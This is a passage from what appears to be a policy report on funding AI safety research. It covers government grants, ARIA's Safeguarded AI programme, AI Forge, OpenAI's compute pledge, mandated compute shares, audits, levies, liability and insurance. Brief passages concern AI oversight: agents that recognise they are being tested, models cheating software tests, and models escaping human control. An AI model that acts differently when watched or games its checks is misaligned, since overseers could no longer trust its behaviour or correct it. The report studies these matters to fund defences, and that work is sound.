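A more recent working paper, "The Returns to Government R&D" (2023) by Andrew Fieldhouse and Karel Mertens, covers the whole American economy. They studied major changes since the Second World War in the research budgets of five federal agencies, using those that politicians had made for reasons unrelated to the state of the economy. Extra civilian research raised business productivity, but only after many years. The estimated return was 150% to 300%, well above Lucking and colleagues' 57.7% for company research, though the methods are too different for a close comparison. Defence research, which is not intended to raise business productivity, had no clear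 effect on it.

None of these outcomes is a good measure of safety research. Patents matter little for oversight methods, so a very successful programme might produce none. A patent count would also rank a tamper-resistant chip above a proof that a popular training method is unsafe. Productivity is also a poor measure, because research that prevents a disaster leaves the economy as it was, and research that justifies delaying a dangerous model could lower measured growth. The studies are good evidence that public money can create research that would not have happened otherwise, and that others build on it, but they don't measure how much risk a safety grant removes.

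There is much less evidence on the ARPA model. Its supporters usually cite the internet and satellite navigation, but a list of successes leaves out failures and doesn't show what ordinary grants would have achieved. Anna Goldstein and colleagues (2020) compared 25 startups that ARPA-E, an energy agency modelled on DARPA, funded in 2010 with similar companies. The funded startups patented more but were no better than other clean-energy startups at raising money or surviving. The sample is tiny, and programme managers had chosen those 25 because they looked promising.

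Howell and three co-authors (2021) tested one part of the question more rigorously by comparing narrow winners and losers in two kinds of US Air Force competition for small companies. Winning improved a company's chances of getting venture capital and later military contracts when companies could propose any idea, but not when officials specified the topic in advance. This suggests that managers can define problems too tightly, but the study didn't test their power to stop projects, which is the most distinctive part of the model.

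### Britain's Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, a pooled fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, provides grants and lets the institute's researchers advise the recipients. It began with over £15 million (AI Security Institute, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025) and later grew to over £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total (UK government, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*). Canadian and Australian public bodies, other companies and philanthropists also contributed. Without a full breakdown, outsiders can't tell how much of the money governments added, or how much the private backers would have spent on similar research anyway.

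The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* describes grants of £50,000 to £1 million for more than 60 projects, averaging about £450,000 each. Recipients can also get cloud computing and credits for commercial models. The range of disciplines, from computer science to cognitive science, suits a field that needs newcomers. But the fund is worth about $36 million at $1.35 to the pound, less than a quarter of what Coefficient Giving promised to Resolution alone.

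The institute announced the first awards in February 2026, so there has been little time for results. The government said at the time that a second round would open in the summer. According to the project's website later that year, applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grants. Any researchers who had prepared in the spring for a second round would have had to look for other funding.

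A separate programme gave 20 projects up to £200,000 each to protect infrastructure and public systems from AI-related risks, according to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. The total is at most £4 million, and it funds society's defences rather than research on controlling AI.

### How Britain's ARPA agency changed course

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows the ARPA model. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme set out to develop a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI act only after a mathematical check. For example, an AI that balanced an electricity grid would have to supply a proof that its plan kept the risk of a blackout below an agreed limit. ARIA hoped that, if this worked in practice, governments and companies would agree to deploy powerful AI only with such checks.

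The plan included £18 million for a nonprofit to develop the machine learning the gatekeeper needed. ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In November 2025, it cancelled the award shortly before the deadline. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that commercial models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop. He already thought it more likely than not that no team would win. A colleague suggested stopping immediately, and ARIA's chief executive agreed.

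ARIA judged that its £18 million, about 30% of the programme's budget, lacked additionality because developers would produce the same thing without it. A conventional grant agency might have completed the competition because it had promised to. But the teams had spent months on proposals that nobody would fund, and good researchers may be less willing to apply to an agency that can change its mind so late.

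ARIA moved the £18 million into free software that helps AI agents write and check mathematical proofs. It also dropped a planned second round of projects in fields such as energy and supply chains, and turned towards cybersecurity. By May 2026, Nora Ammann had replaced Dalrymple as director. *Safeguarded AI*, her revised plan for the programme from that month, gives a second reason for the change: timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

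According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the current call for proposals seeks teams to build secure software with machine-checked proofs, working in eight-week cycles while an outside team tries to break what they build. Companies already buy security software, so the market neglects this part of the programme less than it neglected the original plan. The proof tools could matter more for long-horizon safety. They are meant partly to let a few people audit the work of a much larger number of AI agents, which is a form of scalable oversight.

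The same tools could speed up capabilities research. Dalrymple expected developers to train their models on ARIA's proof tasks, and called this a "win-win" because better models would make the tools more useful. A proof checker is also harder for a model to cheat than ordinary software tests, because the proof has to cover every case. But a model that learns to prove theorems becomes more capable in general, so some of this public safety money may help developers build stronger systems.

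Safeguarded AI, which is due to end in late 2027, shows how quickly the ARPA model can respond to new information. But it is only one example, and nobody can observe what the cancelled nonprofit would have achieved.

### America's AI Forge

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA run AI Forge with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) justifies the programme as a response to market failure, because industry underfunds research problems that "lack immediate commercial payoff". The agencies want to reduce the risk of this research enough that developers start investing in it themselves.

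Some of the problems resemble those of long-horizon safety research. One is to build tests that predict how an AI agent will behave in real use, even if the agent can recognise that it is being tested. Such tests would supply the kind of early measure that helped cancer research. Another is to evaluate scientific work done by AI systems that surpass human experts, which is a version of the scalable oversight problem.

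The terms are less suited to slow work. A university may submit one five-page proposal in each round, and a council of officials invites the best teams to present their ideas and then picks the winners. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives a limit of $1.5 million for the first round, not counting computing. Awards last 12 months, whereas HHMI's biologists had five years and a lenient first review. A team can apply again, since the agencies expect a new round about every six months, but it can't plan a five-year line of research around one-year awards.

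Recipients are expected to release their work under licences that let anyone use it, so developers could adopt a useful method at once. Only US citizens and permanent residents may lead projects. Others can take part with approval, but the rule stops many researchers from leading projects in a field that depends heavily on immigrants. Government-funded national laboratories can't take part.

Eight leading AI companies helped choose the problems at a workshop in January 2026. These companies know where current models fail, but they may be less likely to suggest research that could restrict their business. By August, 129 institutions had joined, but no project had started. Manifund reports that proposals for a second round were due on 6 November, so results are unlikely before late 2027.

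### Other countries

Canada launched an AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, including C$27 million for research managed by CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation. Singapore built its institute on a university centre that began in 2022 with S$50 million for research on trust in digital technology. Japan's institute, which opened in 2024, has concentrated on testing and guidance. Most of these programmes are small, and only part of each budget pays for research on future systems.

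The European Union has put more effort into regulation. In 2025 the European Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help enforcing the AI Act, including ways to assess whether a model might escape human control. This money buys services for a regulator, though some of the methods could be useful to researchers. The EU also funds research on trustworthy AI through its general science programme, where safety competes with many other goals.

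Governments can fund neglected research jointly with other funders. In 2026, ARIA, Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences and others opened a joint call worth up to $10 million total for research on how AI agents behave when they interact. Delaney and colleagues identified this as one of the neglected areas.

### Staff, speed and politics

Public-sector pay makes it harder for governments to hire AI safety researchers. The AI Security Institute advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000 in 2025, which is high for the British civil service but low for a leading developer. It has still recruited more than 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Keeping them can be harder. Irving and two colleagues left to found Resolution, but they are still doing safety research, so their departure was a smaller loss to the field than to the institute.

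The institute's best recruiting advantage may be its priority access to leading models. That access depends largely on the cooperation of developers, who could withdraw it if the institute's findings became too inconvenient. University researchers usually have less access. They can use credits to query a commercial model, but they need its weights to study what happens inside it. They can instead study models with openly available weights, but the results may not hold for the most capable closed models.

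Public funding is also slow. The Alignment Project took almost seven months from its launch to its first awards, while Resolution's grant from Coefficient took six weeks. Some of the delay comes from holding an open competition, which is fairer than a private conversation because people the funder doesn't know can apply. But if very capable AI has a 20% chance of arriving each year, a seven-month delay removes about 12% of a project's chance of finishing in time.

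Elections add another risk because budgets often change with the people in charge, even if governments may in theory be as patient as society. In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects its predecessor had promised, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. It revived the supercomputer the next year. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand grants after a change of administration, although they had all passed peer review.

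Law can provide some protection. The act that created ARIA in 2022 prevents ministers from dissolving it for ten years. Pooled funds also help, because a programme may continue if one government withdraws. Neither guarantees that a particular line of research will survive, as the changes to Safeguarded AI show.

### Computing from Nvidia

Governments have begun to supply the computing power that academic safety researchers need and few universities can afford. Britain's Isambard-AI, a £225 million supercomputer in Bristol, contains 5,448 advanced Nvidia chips, but safety researchers share it with scientists from many other fields.

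In October 2026, Nvidia announced that it would give British researchers $250 million worth of computing, provided through British cloud companies at $50 million a year. The recipients include projects led by Oxford and University College London, as well as Imperial College London, according to The News International's *Nvidia pledges $250 million in compute resources to boost UK AI safety* (2026). The gift's stated value is about seven times the size of the Alignment Project.

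At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, $50 million would keep about 1,900 chips running all year. That is a lot of computing for a few universities, but only 5% to 10% of what Anthropic's internal safety research may use, on the estimates given earlier.

Nvidia's $250 million gift is computing capacity, not cash (EconoTimes, *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research*, 2026). It can't pay researchers' salaries, so it will add most where there are already trained people who lack computing capacity. It may also cost Nvidia much less than $250 million, since a supplier can value its gift at the price it would charge a customer.

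Nvidia has commercial reasons to be generous. It and its partners have announced investments of up to £11 billion in British data centres, with up to 120,000 Nvidia chips. Research on keeping agents under control makes AI easier to sell, which increases demand for chips. Other safety research could reduce Nvidia's sales, such as evidence for limiting large training runs or designs for chips that block them. Researchers who rely on Nvidia's computing might avoid those subjects without being asked to.

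How serious this is depends on the terms of the gift. It would be less serious if an independent panel allocated the computing and a contract guaranteed it for the full five years and gave Nvidia no say over publication. Nvidia had not explained how the laboratories would share the gift when it announced it, according to Radar Digital's *Nvidia announces US$ 250 million for AI safety in the UK* (2026). If the company withdrew, replacing its $50 million of computing a year would cost about £37 million a year, more than half of the £66 million that the AI Security Institute gave as its whole annual budget in 2025.

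## Making developers pay: pledges, required shares, liability and insurance

Grants and donated computing can pay for neglected safety research, but they don't change the developer's incentives. In the earlier example, a project was worth $50 billion to society and only $1 billion to the developer. A grant could fund that project, but the developer would still turn down the next one like it. Other tools make the developer pay, either for research or for the harm its systems might cause.

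| Tool | What makes the developer pay | Who chooses the research | What outsiders have to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge | Its own promise | The developer | Whether it kept the promise |
| Required share | Using computing power | Mostly the developer | Which work counts as safety research |
| Levy | Buying or using computing power | An outside body | How much computing it bought or used |
| Liability | Harming somebody | The developer | Who caused the harm, and how much |
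| Mandatory insurance | Running a risk | The developer and the insurer | How likely and how large the harm is |

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a Superalignment team to work out, within four years, how to control AI systems much more capable than people. OpenAI promised this long-horizon research "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The team planned to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and to train it using scalable oversight.

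OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people ten months later, after both its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had resigned. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that senior managers had routinely refused its requests for extra chips. Kahn relied on half a dozen anonymous sources, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions, but Leike had said publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". A *New Yorker* investigation, summarised by Tech Brew in 2026, put the team's share at 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

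The pledge was too vague for these figures to show whether OpenAI broke it. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% to 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Providing 1% to 2% in the first year would break the pledge under the first two readings but not the third, which would give OpenAI until July 2027 to provide the rest.

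The promise was also smaller than it sounded because it covered only the computing power OpenAI had "secured to date". If OpenAI had given the team a fifth of its 2023 chips for all four years while its total computing power tripled every year, the team's share would have fallen below 1% by the fourth year.

In 2024 five senators wrote to ask whether OpenAI would honour the pledge (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, 2024). The company replied that it would continue to do so (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). Sam Altman then described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for "safety efforts across the entire company" (quoted in NDTV, 2024). The 2023 announcement gives his description some support, because it said that many teams would contribute. But it also described work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT as additional to the new effort. Under Altman's description, OpenAI could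 count that work towards the 20%.

Outsiders could not check any version because OpenAI had not published its total computing power, its method of counting or an auditor's report. Former employees who criticised the company also risked losing their shares under their leaving agreements, though Altman said OpenAI had never enforced that clause. After the team ended, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company would emphasise testing models in development over theoretical work on future ones, a shift in priorities towards product safety.

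### Grants from AI companies

Developers can make a promise easier to check by handing over the money. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI did this with the AI Safety Fund, along with several philanthropists. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* puts the fund at more than $10 million. The four companies founded the Forum, an industry body, but an independent institute administered the grants.

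The fund was tiny compared with the pledge. Even 1% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024 would have been $50 million, five times the size of the fund, so a developer could have fallen far short of its 20% pledge and still spent more on safety than all the fund's backers gave together. Free-riding would lead to small contributions like these.

The fund's rules also excluded most long-horizon work, because it paid only for research on already deployed models. Thinking Machines, another AI developer, offered access to models and support for up to six months through its *Safety Research Grants*. It judged proposals partly on how easily others could apply the method. These terms suit developing a new safety test better than proving a theorem about oversight.

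### Proposals for required shares

A legal minimum for safety research would stop developers from waiting for one another to act. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed that developers use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capabilities research. A developer could meet part of the safety minimum by donating computing power to outside nonprofits.

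Gan reports, citing Anthropic's filing, that the company spent $5.56 billion on computing and infrastructure in the second quarter of 2026. A 25% share of that would have been about $1.4 billion, or about 75% of what all the known outside funders together expected to commit in the whole year.

The proposals published in November focused on measuring how developers use computing power. Dean and Larsen want companies to disclose this as often as every two weeks, and then to cap capabilities work. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the most rapid phase of AI progress by about a year. In a milder example, capabilities research falls from 64% of all computing to 19%. Most of the freed computing power goes to customers, but research with minimal benefit to capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. If all of that is safety research, safety's share of research computing rises from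 about 6% to 37%.

A cap doesn't guarantee that result, because a developer could give all the freed computing power to customers. IFP's proposal leaves companies a similar choice. Once automated AI research passed a set level of danger, the government would encourage them to move resources from it to either safety research or new uses of AI.

ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, suggested a minimum that would begin at a set level of capability. The level is 205 on an index by Epoch AI, on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The post takes the 25% from the share of nuclear plants' construction costs that goes to safety, which is weak evidence about research budgets. The timing is a bigger problem for long-horizon research. The post cites a forecast that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything at about 210, so the extra research would start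 very late.

None of these proposals is law. Amodei's five principles for legislation include auditing and speed limits, but not a minimum share for safety research (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). It calls for independent auditors to assess how companies control their models, but Gan notes that it sets no amount of computing for safety research. The companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026). Those auditors could one day check computing shares too.

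### Relabelling, and what auditors could catch

A developer that used 64% of its computing for capabilities research and 4% for safety could meet a 25% minimum by relabeling 21% of its computing as safety research. Much of its work serves both purposes, so it might be able to do this without lying.

According to *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), an auditor has to check both that the computing they can see follows the reported allocation and that the company has no hidden computing. The second check includes looking for chips the company rents elsewhere or work it contracts out to another firm.

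Records can expose crude cheating. Under Dean and Larsen's plan, each research job would have a log identifying its owner, chips, code and data, and the AI agent that started it. An auditor could trace a new model back to the jobs that produced its training data and check whether the company had labelled any of them as safety research.

Ambiguous work is harder to catch. Dean and Larsen also want companies to describe about 30 projects that they don't classify as capabilities research, chosen at random in proportion to the computing each uses. If a third of that computing actually goes to capabilities research, ten of the descriptions, on average, will be of mislabelled projects. If a reader has a 50% chance of recognising each one, the company escapes notice less than 1% of the time. If the chance is only 10%, because the projects look like ordinary safety work, it escapes notice 36% of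 the time.

The AI Futures Project would avoid much of this problem by making companies publish the code and results of their required safety research. A company that did capabilities research under that label would pay for all of it and share the benefits with its rivals. That sharing, which discourages companies from funding safety research, would also discourage them from cheating. But a company might keep its best models and methods out of the published experiments, which would make the research less relevant. The proposal therefore allows some secrecy, for example about a model's design, and lets auditors decide on further exceptions.

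The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough to do little harm if companies spent it all on capabilities. That makes sense as a trial, but a low minimum is hard to enforce. If an audit can be off by 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reports using 5% for safety research may be using none, while one that reports 25% must be using at least 19%.

Developers that comply honestly could still fund the wrong research. If the minimum is based on computing power, they can meet it by running large experiments but not by paying a mathematician's salary. They would also prefer experiments that improve their next product. Donating computing power to outside groups helps reduce this bias toward product research, but it supports theoretical work only if those groups use AI to do it.

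### Who should give up the computing

A developer required to devote a minimum share of its computing to safety research can take that computing from customers or from capabilities research. Gan compares these options in a model of a single regulated developer, which starts with 50% of its computing in capabilities research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, the modeled developer takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates coding to AI that dominates top human experts.

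Gan assumes that the value of customer services rises with the square root of the computing behind them. Cutting the customers' share from 45% to 35.2% therefore costs them

1 − √(35.2 ÷ 45) = 11.5% of their services

until the 18 months are over. Safety's share rises to 14.8%. Half of safety learning happens without dedicated computing, and the other half also follows a square root, so learning speeds up by a factor of

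½ + ½ × √(14.8 ÷ 5) = 1.36.

Almost tripling the computing for safety research thus speeds up learning by 36% and lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Making more of the same total sacrifice early lowers it to 51%, because knowledge gained early protects for longer. The best schedule Gan found starts with more than a third of all computing in safety research and returns to 5% halfway to the final level of capability.

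Taking the next unit of computing from capabilities research would reduce the danger by 25% more than taking it from customers, because safety researchers would have more time before each advance. Even halving capabilities research would delay its end by only about four months, since the developer's stock of chips keeps growing. But customers would wait longer for better models and for the computing freed when capabilities research ends.

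Gan's test is how much customer services would jump at the finish:

jump = √(customers' share afterwards ÷ customers' share before) − 1.

Extra safety computing should come from capabilities research if services jump by less than 34% at the finish, and from customers if they jump by more. Suppose customers have 35.2% of computing before the finish. If they can use all the computing freed at the finish, their share rises to 95% and services jump by 64%, so the extra safety computing should come from customers. If they can use no more than their original 45%, services jump by only 13%, so it should come from capabilities research. The threshold is a customer share of 63.5% after the finish.

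Which use of computing a developer should cut also depends on how much already goes to capabilities research. When that share is above 64%, each unit removed causes so little delay that the cut should come from capabilities research in either case. In the first half of 2026, at least 73% of Anthropic's spending on computing was for something other than paying customers. This suggests cutting capabilities research, though the 73% includes free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64%. If the cut is large enough, it should also come from capabilities research, because each further reduction in customers' computing hurts them more.

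The risk figures have a much weaker basis than the comparison between the two sources. The 75% chance of catastrophe and the 40% chance under a strict safety regime both come from the AI Futures Project, which offered the 75% figure "for the sake of example". Gan treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, and infers from it that each month of safety work at the original 5% share reduces all later danger by about 8%.

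If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the early schedule lowers it to 14%, and the break-even share stays the same. If safety research is only a tenth as productive, slowing capabilities research reduces danger less than taking computing from customers does. The main calculations assume that danger ends with the 18-month race, and the model doesn't include rivals' responses.

Under the AI Futures Project's minimums, all the cuts would fall on capabilities research, since customers would get 70% of computing instead of 45%. If the only minimum were for safety, the developer could choose what to cut. A developer racing its rivals would probably protect capabilities research and give customers less computing.

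### A levy for shared research

A levy avoids the relabelling problem because the company that pays it doesn't do the research. The government would only have to count chips or computing time, and an outside body would choose the projects. Gan notes that Jones ends his paper on safety spending by asking whether a tax on AI chips should fund safety research.

Australian grain farmers already fund shared research through a compulsory levy, so none of them can free-ride. They pay about 1% of the value of their crops to a research corporation, and the government adds money up to a limit.

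Voluntary research funding can fall when companies face more competition, as it did in the American electricity industry. Utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute in the early 1970s, when Congress was considering a tax on electricity to fund research. Contributions fell in the 1990s as states opened their power markets to competition and utilities became less willing to pay for work that rivals could use. AI developers already compete with companies that could use the safety research they fund.

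A 1% levy on the $720 billion or more that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expected to invest in 2026 would raise over $7 billion, nearly four times the known outside commitments to AI safety. The field could hardly use that much in one year, so a levy would have to start lower or build up a reserve. It would also meet more resistance than a farm levy, because farmers expect the research they fund to raise their yields, while AI companies would be paying for some research that could restrict their products.

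### Does making harm expensive redirect research?

A levy still leaves developers free to ignore the danger in their own projects, whereas charging them for harm gives them a reason to reduce it. The best evidence that such a charge can redirect research comes from the car industry. In "Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change" (2016), Philippe Aghion, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and three co-authors studied patents by car companies and inventors from 1965 to 2005. They classed patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and those for ordinary combustion engines as dirty.

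Fuel prices differed between countries, largely because of taxes, and companies sold in different mixes of countries, so the researchers could compare companies that faced different prices in the same year. A 10% higher fuel price led to about 10% more clean patents and about 6% fewer dirty ones. Companies with a history of clean inventions were also more likely to produce new ones. If safety research is similar, early pressure on developers could have lasting effects, because it would build up teams that go on to find more safety research to do.

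But drivers pay for fuel every week, and they can see which cars use less of it. Liability for an AI disaster would come rarely and could exceed everything the developer owned. The car study is therefore better evidence for a regular charge, such as a risk-based insurance premium, than for lawsuits after a disaster.

Liability can also stop useful research. In "When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?" (2022), Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo studied medical implants in the United States. Around 1990, patients with faulty jaw implants sued the manufacturer. After it went bankrupt, they sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each implant. Lawsuits over silicone breast implants followed. Large suppliers decided that such a small market wasn't worth the risk and stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Patents on implants fell by about a third compared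 with those on other medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected the suppliers from most such lawsuits.

Those lawsuits mostly hurt companies that had not made the faulty products. An earlier study by Galasso and Luo, "Tort Reform and Innovation" (2017), found the opposite effect where liability fell on the technology's users. When American states limited the damages patients could win from doctors, patents on medical devices fell by about 14%. Doctors who faced smaller penalties for injuring patients were apparently less interested in buying devices that prevented injuries.

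For AI, the lesson is to make the developer liable, not everyone who contributed to the system. A small auditing firm or university laboratory might stop working with developers if one accident could bankrupt it. Developers might avoid looking for dangers if a court could use the findings against them, so a liability law would also need to reward them for looking.

Liability could make developers pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals that a developer was risking a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose releasing a model carries a 10% chance of an accident that does $100 million of damage, and a one-in-100,000 chance of a $50 trillion disaster. The expected loss from the disaster is $500 million. To make the developer bear it, a court would have to add $5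 billion to the damages for the smaller accident, because that accident has only a 10% chance of happening.

A developer worth $1 trillion could pay that. But somebody would have to estimate the one-in-100,000 chance. The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the compensation, and here they would be 50 times. And the proposal works only for disasters that are preceded by a warning.

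### Insurance as a source of research money

Insurers sometimes pay for safety research because it reduces their claims. American car insurers fund an institute that crash-tests cars and publishes the results. FM, a mutual insurer owned by its customers, grew out of a group of factory owners in the 1830s and runs laboratories that study fires and explosions.

Cristian Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that the law should require leading AI developers to insure against catastrophic harm. He wants the requirement designed to encourage them to form a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual.

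Such an insurer could pay for research that no member would fund alone. Suppose a project costs $200 million and would reduce the expected claims against each of three developers by $100 million. No single developer would spend $200 million to save $100 million, but a mutual covering all three would fund the project because it would reduce its expected claims by $300 million.

Joining would have to be compulsory, or developers could stay outside the mutual and free-ride on its published results. Trout would also bar pure captives, which are insurers that cover only the company that owns them. A developer with a captive would pay premiums to itself and would still ignore the benefits to its rivals.

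Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for accidents. To counter this, an insurer can make the company pay part of each loss, inspect its work, and charge more for greater risks. But some insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, or settled for checklists that protected companies in court without preventing harm. A single insurer would have no competitors to undercut, but it might have less reason to be efficient. If the companies it insured controlled it, they could agree to hold one another to looser standards.

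American nuclear power is a partial precedent. When an accident costs more than the plant's own insurance covers, the law makes every reactor operator contribute, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Each operator therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others' plants. The law also directs nearly all claims to the operator, which spares suppliers the trouble DuPont had. Trout likewise finds that insurance works best when the law makes one party responsible for the harm.

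For the largest disasters, insurance would add little to the developer's own incentive. If the mutual covered up to $100 billion, a project that cut the chance of a $50 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points would save the mutual an expected $100 million. That is a tenth of what the project is worth to a developer worth $1 trillion, and 0.2% of what it is worth to society. The mutual would struggle to offer much higher limits, because the world's reinsurers, which insure other insurers, had less than $1 trillion of capital in total in 2025. A mutual would be more useful against accidents that cost a few billion dollars, if preventing them also required research relevant to worse ones.

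It would also tend to favour quick results. If the $300 million saving came once, in ten years, it would be worth $184 million today at a 5% discount rate, which is less than the project's cost. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its proposed legal limit on each developer's monthly risk similarly "may not adequately incentivize long-run safety research". A mandate could require the mutual to spend a fixed share of its premiums on long-horizon work, which would then be a research levy collected by an insurer.
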